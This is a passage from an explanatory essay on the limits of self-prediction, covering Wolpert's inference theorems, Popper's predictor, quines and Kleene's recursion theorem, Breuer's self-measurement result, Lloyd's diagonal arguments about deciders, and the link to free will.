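Both proofs use only the facts that an answer is 1 or −1 and that the device's answer is part of the history it is answering about. They don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or the number of steps a computer can take. Both theorems therefore hold even in a small, finite, classical universe, and even for a computer that could solve the halting problem.

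Even telling the device the correct answer in advance would not help. Suppose somebody asks it whether its answer is −1, and its input includes the note "You will answer 1, so the correct answer is −1". If the device follows the note and answers −1, the note was false. If it ignores the note and answers 1, the note was true and the device is wrong. Wolpert observes that the device always gets this question wrong, whereas chaos or quantum effects would lead us to expect a predictor that is merely unreliable.

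The proofs also don't depend on time, because each member of U is a whole history. A device that answers questions about the past or about what is in front of it also has an answer function, and someone can ask it whether its answer is −1. Wolpert concludes that no general-purpose memory or measuring instrument can be infallible.

He does not think that telling people a prediction about themselves is what makes it fail. In a footnote to the 2007 paper, he rejects a claim close to MacKay's, that a prediction about someone can't allow for the effect of their learning it. Engineers who design adaptive control systems routinely allow for such effects.

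### Devices that are usually right

In 2000, Wolpert left open what would happen if predictors only had to be right with some probability. The 2017 paper gives each history a probability and scores devices on their accuracy. For a yes-or-no variable, a device's accuracy is its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, averaged over the two questions, with the best set-up for each. A device that is always right has an accuracy of 1, and one that guesses by tossing a coin has an accuracy of 0.

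Suppose two devices are trying to infer each other, each has two equally likely set-ups, and their set-ups are statistically independent. Wolpert proves that the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Both can have an accuracy of 1/2, for instance if each always gets one of its questions right and guesses on the other question, which makes it right 75% of the time on average. A short calculation gives a slightly stronger limit in this case. The accuracies can't add up to more than 1, so if one device is perfect, the other does no better than chance.

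The bound depends heavily on the set-ups being independent. Suppose that 94% of the time both devices are asked "Is the other's answer 1?" and give the same answer. The other three combinations of questions each come up 2% of the time, and the devices then give different answers. Each device is right about 98% of the time when asked whether the other's answer is 1, and always right when asked whether it is −1. The set-ups that lead to a contradiction are still possible but rare. Wolpert shows that both accuracies can come as close to 1 as we like in this way, and he calls the second theorem only "barely true" once histories have probabilities.

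### How much self-prediction is left

The first demon theorem allows a machine to predict its own actions. In the last column of the table of four histories, we can let "cloudy" mean "the device prints 1 at noon" and "clear" mean "the device prints 0 at noon". The device is then a version of the noon program. It answers questions about its own later output and is right in every history the laws allow. Such a program is easy to write, since it only has to fix its digit before it answers.

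The program can't infer the answer it is giving at 11:30. This prevents it from inferring its noon digit only if the digit depends on that answer in certain ways. Suppose it prints 1 at noon whenever it has answered yes and 0 whenever it has answered no, whatever the question was. Then either answer to "Will you print 1?" is correct, and either answer to "Will you print 0?" is wrong. By Wolpert's standard the program doesn't infer its digit, because it would have to answer both questions correctly. But if somebody asked it to name the digit, it could name 1, answer yes and be right.

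The theorem also applies only to a single answer, and a machine can give several. As with Ismael's question, a second screen on the same computer, or the same screen later, could give the correct answer. Wolpert treats each of these as the answer of a separate device, so the noon program can correctly report at 11:40 what it answered at 11:30.

Which question a device cannot answer correctly depends on how it expresses its answers. If −1 means yes and 1 means no, any answer to "Is your display showing −1?" is correct, and any answer to "Is your display showing 1?" is wrong. Reversing these meanings resembles swapping the labels on Holton's buttons, except that here the swap only changes which of the two questions has no correct answer.

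Wolpert requires a predictor to answer every question anyone can think of because, he argues, this is what separates knowledge from mere correlation. The temperature of a rock on the Moon depends on whether the rock is in sunlight, but the rock doesn't know that it is in sunlight, because it can't answer questions about it. This is a good reason to require that a predictor can answer questions about what it claims to know, but a weaker reason to require that it answer each of them with a yes or no that doesn't make itself false. The predictor facing Holton's box could also know the right colour without being able to announce it.

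Wolpert writes that these limits are unavoidable but "often they are not relevant", because we usually want a device to infer only certain variables. His theorems rule out an infallible predictor of everything, even one that works in secret. They exclude very little of what people ordinarily mean by predicting their own actions, since a prediction and the act it predicts are usually different events.

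### Limits that depend on the laws

An embedded agent may also have to learn about the things around it, and what it can learn can depend heavily on the laws of its universe. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies this in a deterministic toy universe of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. An observer in this universe is a physical system, and part of its state serves as its record. It learns about another object only by interacting with it in a way that leaves the record correlated with the object. The interaction also involves an apparatus, and the observer may know a lot or a little about the apparatus's initial state.

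The paper, published in August 2026, works out what such observers can learn about the object's state before the interaction, its state afterwards, and both at once through a repeatable measurement. A measurement is repeatable if doing it again immediately would give the same result. In the table below, "half" means at most half of the object's variables, such as the positions of its particles but not their momenta.

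| Observer's knowledge of the apparatus | Share of the observer's state in its record | Object's past | Object's future | Both, by a repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | half | half | nothing | nothing |
| none | all | everything | nothing | nothing |
| half | half | half | half | half |
| half | all | everything | everything | half |
| complete | half or all | everything | everything | everything |

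Prediction is never easier than learning about the past, and it is impossible for an observer that knows nothing about the apparatus. To learn about the past, the observer can swap states with the object. The observer's state is then what the object's state was, but the object is now in a state that the observer may know nothing about. To predict, the observer needs the same information in both its record and the object after the interaction. If the object and the apparatus could have started in any combination of states, then under the laws of this universe the object and the observer can end up in any combination of states, so a given record is compatible with every possible state of the object.

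Gonda and colleagues contrast their results with Wolpert's, which don't depend on the universe's laws. Their own results depend on the interactions that the toy universe allows and on the information the observer starts with, and they disappear if the observer knows the exact initial state of the apparatus. Wolpert's device would still fail on a question about its own answer, however much initial information it had.

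The limits in the toy universe are also limits on learning about another object. An observer whose record contains its whole state may still be unable to predict anything about the object, so incomplete self-knowledge can't be the reason. Limits of this kind would affect what the version of the noon program that prints 1 if the room is warmer than 20 °C can learn about the room from its sensor, but would not prevent it from knowing which digit it prints at any given temperature.

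## The machine that stores a description of itself

In the toy universe, an observer can use its whole state to record something else. Recording itself is harder, because the record is then part of what it has to describe. In 1950, Karl Popper based an argument against self-prediction on this difficulty, in a two-part paper on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics. A program can still contain its complete source code, but it generally can't contain a complete description of its current state.

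### Popper's predictor

Popper wanted a testable version of Laplace's determinism. Baczyński (1999) explains in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* that Popper replaced Laplace's demon with a predictor, a machine that is part of the physical world, obeys its laws and measures with finite accuracy. Popper's "scientific determinism" is the claim that such a machine could predict the future state of any closed physical system from inside the system, as precisely as we like. He also required that the predictor be able to calculate in advance how accurate its measurements must be, so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on poor data.

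Such a predictor can't always avoid predicting itself. According to Takács, Popper's reason is that once the system being predicted acquires information about the predictor, that system's behaviour depends on the predictor's. The two then form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself too.

Popper named his first argument after the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life and realises that the longer he writes, the further he falls behind. A predictor that tries to describe itself completely has to describe everything it does, including the describing. If it needs two seconds to describe each second of its activity, it is thirty minutes behind after an hour and an hour behind after two. Popper also imagined a man drawing a plan of the room he is in. He can never complete it, because the plan never shows what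 his hand is drawing at that moment.

But a description can cover many events at once, and it can be written before they happen. A program that repeats the same million steps every second can describe an hour of its activity in one sentence. The man could decide in advance where his last stroke will go, and draw the room as it will look when he finishes. His plan would have to include a picture of the plan, which would include a smaller picture, and so on. At a scale of 1:50, though, the plan of a five-metre room is 10 centimetres wide, the picture of the plan is 2 millimetres wide, and the next picture would be thinner than a pencil line. Popper asked only for finite precision, and at finite precision the regress stops. So his argument applies to a predictor that has to observe each of its actions before recording it, but not to one that can work out its actions beforehand.

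Baczyński also reports the argument that if we knew today what scientists will discover in a thousand years, those discoveries would not belong to the future. A scientist therefore can't predict what she will know tomorrow, and Popper inferred that she can't predict how she will act tomorrow either. That doesn't follow, because she may not know how tomorrow's experiment will turn out but still know that she will publish the result whatever it is.

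### The question about consistency

Popper's second argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A set of axioms is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. If a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a program could list it, then nobody can prove its consistency from those axioms alone. Popper imagined asking a predictor, at some later time, whether the information it then has is consistent. He argued that the predictor can't predict whether it will be able to answer.

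Rummens and Cuypers reply that we can build a better predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an error message. It can easily predict that it will print the error message, which is the only physical event involved. Embedded predictability covers events, and the consistency of a set of axioms is not an event.

This reply seems right, and a deadline makes it stronger. Even a predictor that tries to answer Popper's question will have printed "yes", "no" or nothing by noon, and a finite number of steps determines which, whereas Gödel's theorem is about proofs of any length. But refusing to answer is not a good defence against every argument of this kind. *Undecidability everywhere?*, which credits Popper with considering these issues as early as the 1940s, applies the diagonal argument to an agent that runs a supposed universal predictor on the agent's own code. Because the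 agent's action is a physical event, a predictor that declines to predict it isn't universal, even though it makes no mistake.

Popper concluded from the failure of self-prediction that classical physics contains an indeterminacy much like that of quantum mechanics. His arguments could not establish this even if they were all sound. They would refute scientific determinism, which he defined as requiring that a system be predictable from within, but they would not refute determinism itself.

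### A program that has its own source code

A similar regress seems to prevent a program from containing its own text. To print a text, the program has to contain that text and also the instruction to print it, so it looks as if the program must always be longer than what it prints. This short program, in the programming language Python, shows that this is wrong:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
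```

The first line stores a template of the whole program under the name `s`. The template has a gap, marked `%r`, where the template itself should go. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (The symbols `\n` start a new line, and `%%` comes out as a single `%`.) The output is exactly the program's two lines. There is no regress because the template doesn't contain itself. The program uses it twice, once as a pattern and once as the text that fills the gap.

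Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A small change lets it do something other than print its text:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

This program puts its own source code in `me`, counts the characters and prints 67, which is correct.

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any program that does something with a text it is given, another program does the same thing with its own source code. This result is called the *recursion theorem*. The second program might check its code for errors, send somebody a copy, or carry out the code's instructions step by step. *Embedded Agency* relies on quining to let an agent and its universe, both of them programs, refer to each other.

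A program can therefore have its own code and still be unable to predict what that code will do. A Turing machine with two symbols and five states, whose table has only ten lines, can run for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. A program may have to run its code to determine what the code does, and according to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, every universal predictor is "too slow" to predict its own actions.

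### Why the current state doesn't fit

A program's source code stays the same while the program runs, but its state changes. The state includes everything in memory and the point the program has reached in its instructions. If two computers run identical copies of the program that counts the lines in its log file, and one log has 41 lines while the other has 42, the two copies will print different digits.

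A machine with eight bits of memory and a program built into its wiring can be in 2⁸ = 256 states. A record that can describe any of them needs all eight bits, which leaves the machine no memory to work with. If the machine instead uses five bits for the record and three for its work, there are 32 possible records, and each can occur with any of eight patterns of working bits. A given record can correctly describe the whole state for only one of those eight patterns, so the record is correct in at most 32 of the 256 states, whatever code the machine uses. In general, a machine that keeps k bits to work with can describe itself completely in at most one in 2ᵏ of its states, which is less than one in a million when k is 20.

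A designer can restrict the machine to states it describes correctly. Suppose four of the eight bits are working bits, the other four are a record that copies them, and the wiring always changes both halves together. The machine then stays within 16 states. In each of them the record gives the machine's entire state, because both halves hold the same pattern. The machine always has a complete and current description of itself, which takes up half its memory. A smaller record would not be enough if the working bits can take any pattern. Three record bits, for instance, have only eight patterns, too few to distinguish the 32 patterns of five working bits.

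If the working bits can't take every pattern, a shorter record may be enough to describe them. For example, if a machine always starts with its memory full of zeros and receives no input, the number of steps it has taken completely describes its state to anyone who knows the wiring. The step number is no longer enough once the machine receives inputs that its designer can't foresee.

The machine can read its own memory, so for many purposes it doesn't need a separate record of itself. But to work out a future state by simulation, it needs a copy that it can change step by step without disturbing the original.

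### Measuring oneself from inside

The counting argument doesn't work for systems with infinitely many states. In classical physics, a particle's position along a line is a number with infinitely many digits, and one such number can encode two others. For example, we can combine 0.135… and 0.246… into 0.123456… by alternating their digits. A single particle therefore has enough possible positions to encode both its own position and another particle's.

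In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Breuer proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The proof assumes that the observer's reading is part of the observer's own physical state, and that at least two states of the system differ only outside the observer. It also assumes that a reading can't indicate a state of the system in which the observer would have a different reading.

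To identify s, the observer would need a reading that indicates only s. By the last assumption, the observer must have this reading when the system is in s. Likewise, it must have the reading that identifies s′ when the system is in s′. But the observer is in the same state in both cases, so it has the same reading, which can't indicate only s and also only s′. The proof doesn't depend on how the system changes over time, so the theorem holds whether the laws are deterministic or random. It covers both classical and quantum systems.

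The eight-bit machine with two matching halves identifies its state correctly whenever it is in one of its 16 permitted states. If a fault changed one of the working bits but not its copy, the record would be wrong and would contain no sign of the error. Breuer's theorem is about all the states of the system, including those that a well-built machine never reaches, so it does not rule out correct identification within the permitted states.

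Breuer also concludes that an observer can't measure Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen (EPR) correlations between itself and a system outside it. These are correlations between two quantum systems that a full description of each system on its own leaves out. A second observer, separate from both, doesn't face this limit, but it can't distinguish all the states of the larger system that also includes itself.

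Like the memory limit, the theorem doesn't rule out self-prediction, because the noon program only has to sort its states into those that lead to 0 and those that lead to 1.

### An agent smaller than its world

The size problem in *Embedded Agency* is about the whole world, not only the agent. A complete model of Emmy's world would include her and the model in her head, along with everything else, and she is too small to store one. The survey mainly discusses how this affects learning. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent starts with a large collection of hypotheses, each a complete description of a possible world, and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. Emmy can't store even one complete, true description of her world.

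Size alone doesn't quite prove this, because a short sentence can describe a wall of a million identical tiles. Similarly, a large universe could in principle have simple laws and a simple beginning. Emmy might store both, just as a program stores its source code. But she could not learn from them where in the universe she is or what is happening around her now, unless she could work out all of history up to the present. For an agent in a world as varied as ours, the claim seems to hold.

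If the truth is among an agent's hypotheses, then in the long run its Bayesian predictions do nearly as well as those of someone who knew the truth from the start. If the truth is not among them, this guarantee no longer holds, and the agent can become almost certain of a false hypothesis. Suppose an agent wants to learn how often it finishes its tasks on time, and has only two hypotheses, 90% and 10%, which it considers equally likely. It actually finishes half of them on time, at random, so both hypotheses are false. Each task it finishes on time multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by nine, and each late one divides them by nine. After 100 tasks, the chance is better than one in three that the numbers of on-time and late tasks differ by at least ten, in which case the agent favours one hypothesis by odds of more than three billion to one.

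A third hypothesis, "50%", would solve the problem and take up hardly any memory. It leaves out most facts about the agent and its world, but it is true, and the agent needs only a rough hypothesis of the right kind.

### Rough models

Many people first respond to the size problem by saying that an agent doesn't need a complete model of itself. When we think ahead to a difficult conversation, we picture roughly what someone like us would say, without simulating our own neurons. A related open problem in *Embedded Agency* is how an agent can keep several models of the same world at different levels of detail and move between them.

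Some rough models keep everything needed for a particular prediction. Suppose that the eight-bit machine treats its memory as a number from 0 to 255 and adds 3 at every step, wrapping around to 0 after 255. The number switches between odd and even at every step, so the machine can predict which it will be at any later step by storing one bit that records which it is now. Now suppose that the machine instead halves the number at each step and drops any remainder. Both 4 and 6 are even, but half of 4 is even and half of 6 is odd, so the same one-bit model can't reliably predict even the next step. A rough model can predict its own later states without error if any two machine states that it treats as the same always lead to states that it also treats as the same.

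Models that come close to this standard are often good enough. A predictor can often allow for its effect on its surroundings without tracking its own steps, although Popper thought that predictions from inside the world could be accurate only as far as we can neglect that effect. A computer that draws 100 watts gives off 360 kilojoules of heat in an hour, which would warm a small office by about six degrees if it all stayed in the air. The version of the noon program that predicts whether the room will be warmer than 20 °C can include this heat in its forecast, whatever calculations produce it.

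An agent with a rough model of itself can't answer every question from that model, and it can't always tell which questions the model is too rough to answer. The machine that has stored only "even" can't work out from its model whether the number was 4 or 6. If the model includes the wiring that makes the difference matter, the machine could still report that it can't predict what comes next. An agent whose model also leaves out that part of the wiring would make a confident mistake.

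## The decider that asks what it will decide

An agent whose rough model isn't good enough can try an exact method instead, which is to run itself and see what happens. The noon program has its own source code and can read its own memory, so at 11:00 it could start a full simulation of itself. Suppose its instructions for answering questions are these:

```
to answer question q:
    simulate this whole program answering q
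    give the answer that the simulation gives
```

This program never answers. The simulated program follows the same instructions, so it starts by simulating the program answering q, and that simulation does the same. Counting steps proves this. If the program answered after t steps, the simulation alone would take at least t steps, and giving the answer would take at least one more. So t would be at least t + 1, which is impossible for a finite number. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, then after a million steps the simulation has covered 100,000 steps, the simulation inside it has covered 10,000, and the sixth one down has just taken its first. Unlike the man drawing a plan of his room, who could stop once the picture of the plan was thinner than a pencil line, the program can't stop at any depth, because each level gets its answer from the level below.

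The regress occurs only if the program fully simulates itself on the same input. If the noon digit comes from a background calculation, the program can simulate that calculation and leave out the part of itself that answers questions. It can also simulate itself answering some other question, or stop the simulation after a fixed number of steps and give a default answer.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) applies the regress to a computer that simulates the whole universe it is in, and concludes that an exact simulation can't run faster than the universe. Suppose one started at 11:00 and ran at double speed. At 11:01 it would show the world as it will be at 11:02. That world includes the computer, which will be showing 11:04, and the computer at 11:04 will be showing 11:08, and so on without end. A finite memory can't hold all these pictures in full detail unless the world is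 extremely repetitive. An astronomer can still predict an eclipse years ahead because her calculation leaves out the computer and nearly everything else.

### Deciders without a deadline

The regress rules out only one method of self-prediction, and ruling out every method takes a diagonal argument. Lloyd (2013) used two such arguments in *A Turing test for free will* to explain why people don't know what they will decide until they have thought it through. He defines a *decider* as anything that takes in a problem and produces a yes-or-no decision, such as a person, a dog or a thermostat. He assumes that a Turing machine can in principle simulate the laws of physics, with a source of random numbers if necessary. Each decider then corresponds to a program d that, given a problem k, answers yes, answers no or runs forever.

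Suppose somebody claims to have a universal predictor P. It is a program that always stops, and for any d and k it outputs "yes", "no" or "never", depending on what d will do when given k. We can then write a program D:

```
given the code of a program d:
    run P to find out what d will do when given its own code
    if P outputs "yes", answer "no"
    otherwise, answer "yes"
```

Now we give D its own code. If P outputs "yes", D answers no. If P outputs "no" or "never", D answers yes. P is wrong in each case, so there is no universal predictor. The proof that no program solves the halting problem is almost the same, except that P only has to output whether d will ever stop. D runs forever if P outputs that it will stop, and stops if P outputs that it won't.

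*Uncomputability and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) gives a similar proof, in which D represents an agent who falsifies predictions about herself. She can run P herself, so nobody has to tell her the prediction. Lloyd writes that one can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all decisions all the time.

This proof depends on programs that may run for any length of time, but real deciders usually have a deadline. Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment. If we count silence at the deadline as "no", every decision becomes computable, because a predictor can simulate the decider up to the deadline and see whether it has answered. The remaining question is how long the prediction takes.

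### A table of deciders

For deciders with a deadline, Lloyd used a method that the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Each decider has a time bound T, which depends on the combined length of its code and the problem. If the bound is n², for instance, a decider whose code has 1,000 symbols gets 2.25 million steps for a problem of 500 symbols. A problem can be any text, including the code of a decider. Here are the decisions of four deciders about one another's code and their own:

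| Decider | A's code | B's code | C's code | D's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **yes** | yes | no | no |
| B | no | **no** | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |
| D | no | yes | no | **no** |

The diagonal is yes, no, yes, no. Flipping each entry gives no, yes, no, yes. This new row differs from A's in the first column, B's in the second, C's in the third and D's in the fourth. With only four deciders in the table, a fifth could easily have the new row. But the full table is infinite and has a row for every program, showing what that program has answered by its deadline. The flipped diagonal of the full table differs from every row, so no program can produce it by the deadline.

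Let P be a program that correctly predicts every entry in the table. Let G be a program that takes the code of a decider d, runs P to find out what d will answer when given its own code, and answers the opposite. If P is fast enough for G to meet its deadline, then G has a row in the table, and that row is the flipped diagonal. But then G, given its own code, would have to answer the opposite of what it does answer, which is impossible. So P can't be that fast.

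Lloyd concludes that any general method of prediction must sometimes take strictly longer than T. This slightly overstates the result, because G also needs a few steps to copy its input and reverse the answer. If P takes exactly T steps to predict "no", G can't answer "yes" in time. Its failure to answer by T counts as "no", so P's prediction is correct. The argument proves that for every method of prediction, there is a decider and a problem for which the method is either wrong or doesn't finish early enough to leave those few steps before the decider's time limit.

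As with Holton's box, the case that causes the failure depends on the predictor. For any single decision, some fast predictor gives the right answer, because "always predict yes" and "always predict no" are both very fast and one of them is right, although we may not know which.

A general predictor also doesn't have to be very late. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about T² steps are enough, and a year later Fred Hennie and Stearns reduced this to about T log T. The noon program can take 3.6 trillion steps between 11:00 and noon. Ignoring constant factors, the first bound gives about 400 million years for that many steps, and the second gives about 42 hours. On a computer that can go straight to any memory cell, which a Turing machine can't, simulating another program slows it down only by a constant factor, like the noon program's factor of ten.

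### What one decider can know about herself

Lloyd goes much further in his summary, where he writes that a time-limited decider capable of universal computation takes longer to simulate her decision process than to go through it. Elsewhere he writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions has to do, on average, at least as much computation as we do. The diagonal argument is about the worst case for a method that has to work on every decider, so it can't establish anything about averages. Even if simulating a decision always takes longer than making it, there are other ways to predict a decision.

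Many deciders are easy to predict:

- A program spends an hour on an elaborate analysis, ignores the result and answers yes. Anyone who reads the last line of its code knows the answer straight away.
- A deterministic program faced the same problem yesterday, with the same inputs, and saved its answer. It can look the answer up.
- A program answers yes if the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion is even, and it adds them one at a time. At a billion additions a second, this takes about 17 minutes. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum as 500,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,001, which is even, so the program will answer yes.

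In the last two cases, the program could easily make the prediction itself if its programmer included a routine for looking up old answers or applying the formula.

Lloyd gives another example in an appendix. For years, he and his wife went to lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe called Josie's. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then choose the same dish as always, a half portion of stuffed chillies. His wife always knew he would. Lloyd tells the story to show that our choices may be less mysterious to others than to ourselves. But his wife presumably predicted his order by remembering his past ones, not by simulating his brain. He could remember them too, so he could have made the same prediction with as little effort.

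Lloyd also has an argument specifically about self-prediction. He gives each decider a second input, which can hold the code of another decider for her to simulate. Let d(d′, k) be what d answers when asked what d′ would decide about problem k. If d′ is d herself, the question is about her own decision, and Lloyd defines the function f_k(d) = d(d, k) to give her answer. He points out that no program computes this function, and infers that a decider must sometimes fail to answer questions about her own future decisions.

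This inference doesn't follow, because f_k keeps the problem fixed and varies the decider. One of its values is Alice's answer about Alice, another is Bob's answer about Bob, and so on for every possible decider. f_k is uncomputable, so no single program gives all these answers correctly. But f_k has only one value for Alice, and some very short program prints it.

To find out what Alice can know about herself, we should keep her fixed and vary the problem k. By Lloyd's definition, she answers a question about her own decision on k by simulating that decision, which gives the same result as making it. She avoids the regress because she simulates herself deciding about k, not answering the question about that decision. So if Alice always reaches a decision, she can correctly answer every question of this kind, though she may not be able to do so before she makes the decision.

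The sharper form of Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem limits how quickly anyone can predict a single decider. For any reasonable time bound T, there is a set of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in about T log T steps each, but no program can solve them all in substantially fewer than T. If Alice runs the T log T program, nobody, including Alice, can have a method that gives all her answers in much less than T steps. But if her hardest decisions take her an hour at a billion steps a second, T is about 100 billion steps. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem would still allow a predictor that needs only two minutes.

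People sometimes sum up results like these by saying that a system can't compute its next output before it computes it. Taken literally, this is trivially true of every system. A more interesting claim is that no part of the system can have the answer long before the part that acts on it. This is approximately true of Alice on her hardest problems, but false of the program that adds up a trillion numbers if the formula is also in its memory.

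### Competing with predictors of the same speed

Alice might give up on certainty and try to assign probabilities to her answers just as well as any other program of her speed could, but in one precise sense, no program can do this.

Consider the class of predictors that assign probabilities to an endless sequence of bits and take at most c × 2ⁿ steps on the nth bit, for some constant c. The constant can differ between predictors, because complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors in running time when they define a class. A predictor L *dominates* a rival if, for every n, the rival's probability for the true first n bits is at most a fixed multiple of L's. It is a theorem that no predictor in this class dominates every predictor in the class.

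The proof uses a sequence in which some bits are harder to compute than others. Computing the nth bit takes 2ⁿ steps multiplied by the number of times that n can be halved evenly, and a predictor that uses less time can do no better than guess at random. The proof assumes that such bits exist. If c is 2, L can compute every bit except those whose position is a multiple of 8, which it has to guess. A rival for which c is 3 guesses only at multiples of 16. By the thousandth bit, L has guessed 125 times and the rival 62 times, so the rival is 2⁶³ (about nine billion billion) times as likely to have got every bit right, and this factor keeps growing. The rival is in the same class as L, since it takes only 50% more time, and a predictor for which c is 4 beats the rival in the same way.

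The problem is only that a little more time always allows better predictions. The sequence doesn't react to predictions, and no program in the proof has to refer to itself. So if the bits are Alice's future answers, she can't rely on having the best predictor that runs at her speed, even if she doesn't want to defy it. The theorem still allows a predictor that dominates every predictor in some slower class.

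### An experiment that contains its own predictor

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, August 2026) turns the diagonal argument into a design for a laboratory experiment. The predictor, A, is a program that reads a complete description of an experiment and always forecasts, by a stated deadline, which of two detectors will register a photon. The experiment's controller contains a copy of A. The recursion theorem, which also explains how a program can print its own code, lets it contain a description of the whole experiment, including the controller. The controller runs A on this description, reads the forecast and sends the photon to the other detector.

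The optical part is a standard Mach–Zehnder interferometer. One beam splitter gives the photon two possible paths, and a second brings them back together. If the controller leaves the paths alone, the photon always arrives at detector 0. If it shifts the light wave on one path by half a wavelength, the photon always arrives at detector 1. The controller therefore makes A's forecast wrong by shifting the wave when A forecasts detector 0 and leaving the paths alone when A forecasts detector 1.

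The controller has to finish before the photon reaches the part of the path where the shift happens, so the photon may need a long detour. Wani and colleagues mention existing control electronics whose feedback loop takes 446 nanoseconds. Light travels about 134 metres in that time, and running A could take much longer.

An ideal interferometer sends the photon to a definite detector at either setting, so quantum randomness does not cause the prediction to fail. It would still fail if the controller lit one of two lamps instead. In a real interferometer, imperfect interference would send a few photons to the wrong detector, and A would occasionally be right by accident.

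Holton's box has to be given a prediction before it can do the opposite, whereas the controller in this experiment produces the prediction itself by running a copy of A. Even if somebody runs A secretly in another building, they get the same wrong forecast. Wani and colleagues add that making A random doesn't help, because the controller reads whichever forecast A produces and does the opposite. That is true of the copy inside the controller, but if A tosses a fair coin, a separate run in the other building makes its own toss and will be right half the time.

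A slower predictor can also succeed. If it has enough time to simulate the controller, including the controller's copy of A, it can compute A's forecast and predict the opposite. Wani and colleagues stress that their result concerns the worst case, and that A may be very accurate on ordinary experiments.

They also propose a remedy called a *Gödel-safe* architecture. During a run, no information that depends on the description of that run may reach a control that affects the outcome. The controller can still respond to measurements and save its analysis for a later run. Current quantum error-correction systems already meet this condition, because they respond to measurement data and don't read their own programs. The noon program could be fixed the same way, by keeping its answer in a part of memory that its printing routine never reads. This remedy prevents A's forecast from making itself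 false, but A may still fail because it lacks time or data.

### A copy on a faster machine

The time-limited theorem concerns the number of steps a computation takes, not how long those steps take to run. A copy of Alice that takes the same steps on a machine a hundred times faster will reach her decision long before she does, without contradicting the theorem. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates your brain in this way and shows you your decision while you are still working it out. He thinks this would be demoralising, though one advantage is that you could let the computer make all your decisions from then on.

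The copy needs every input that will influence the original. If the noon program's digit depends on a phone call at 11:45, a copy that finishes at 11:06 lacks that input. When the copy has all the inputs and nobody feeds its result to the original, there is no further difficulty.

If the original will read the result, the copy has to include the effect of reading it. Suppose the colleague's fast machine can simulate the noon program's hour in six minutes, and he is going to announce his prediction to the program at 11:30. The simulation reaches 11:30 after three minutes and then needs the prediction as an input, but there is no prediction yet. The colleague can continue the simulation twice, once with the program reading "0" and once with it reading "1". Each continuation takes another three minutes, so by 11:09 he knows what the program will do after either announcement. He can then announce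 a digit that will come true, if there is one. If there isn't, a faster machine would let him find that out sooner, but it wouldn't give him a correct prediction to announce.

Trying every possible announcement quickly becomes impractical. If the announcement is a 20-bit text instead of a single digit, there are about a million possibilities, and trying them all at three minutes each would take about six years. The colleague would have to hope that he finds a suitable text early, or that most of its details don't affect the program.

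Whether such a copy helps an agent predict *itself* depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the fast machine belongs to a colleague, the colleague has made the prediction. If the machine is an extra processor in the noon program's computer, the computer has predicted its own output, and the slow processor produces the same digit later.

### The feeling of freedom

Lloyd mainly wanted to explain why people feel free. He cites surveys from several cultures in which most people believed both that the world is mechanistic and that they have free will, and he argues that it is rational to believe both. Even in a deterministic world, he says, a decider can't in general know her decision without going through a process at least as involved as making it, so the decision naturally seems open until she has made it. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist in a deterministic world, can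 treat this unpredictability as a central feature of freedom, while incompatibilists can use it to explain the illusion of freedom.

Lloyd proposes a test of four questions that you answer about yourself: Are you a decider? Could a computer in principle simulate your reasoning? Can you at least partly simulate your own behaviour and that of others? Can you predict your decisions beforehand? If you answer yes to the first three and no to the last, you probably believe you have free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system could pass if programmers let it answer questions about its own workings, though Lloyd doesn't think it would have to be conscious to pass.

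Lloyd's proofs don't support his claim that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. A man who has eaten porridge every morning for thirty years can truthfully say he knows what he will choose tomorrow, even though he can't predict every decision of every possible decider.

The lunches at Josie's are also a problem for Lloyd's explanation of the feeling of freedom. He felt that anything was possible even though he was about to make one of the most predictable decisions of his week. To feel this way, he only had to be undecided and not thinking about his past orders. His theorems about the hardest cases don't apply to these lunches, so they can't explain why he felt free when ordering.

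Being unpredictable also doesn't make a decision free. Lloyd himself says that if you toss a coin because you can't make up your mind, the coin determines the decision, not you. The program G only reverses whatever P outputs, so it is no freer than Holton's box, even though P can't predict it in time. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) quotes a similar objection by the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord. Stephen Wolfram had traced the apparent freedom of the will to computations that have no shortcut, and Bringsjord replied that a will can appear free without being free.

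Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth argue from their version of the proof that free will must come from something uncomputable and outside physics, and that a computer therefore can't simulate it. But the agent in the proof is an ordinary program of a few lines, so it has no power that a computer lacks. The proof shows only that no general predictor exists. They also describe a saint who freely chooses the good every time, so even on their account a perfectly predictable person can be free.

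Predictions matter more directly in some accounts of freedom. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) analyses a demanding kind of freedom, in which nothing may settle which option comes about before the act itself does. Clech counts any predictor connected to the decider as part of the same system. If a fast copy of Alice is wired to her and already holds her decision, her later act only carries out what the system already contained. A completely isolated copy makes no difference. Clech contrasts this with the philosopher Christian List's account, which requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control, but neither indeterminism nor unpredictability.

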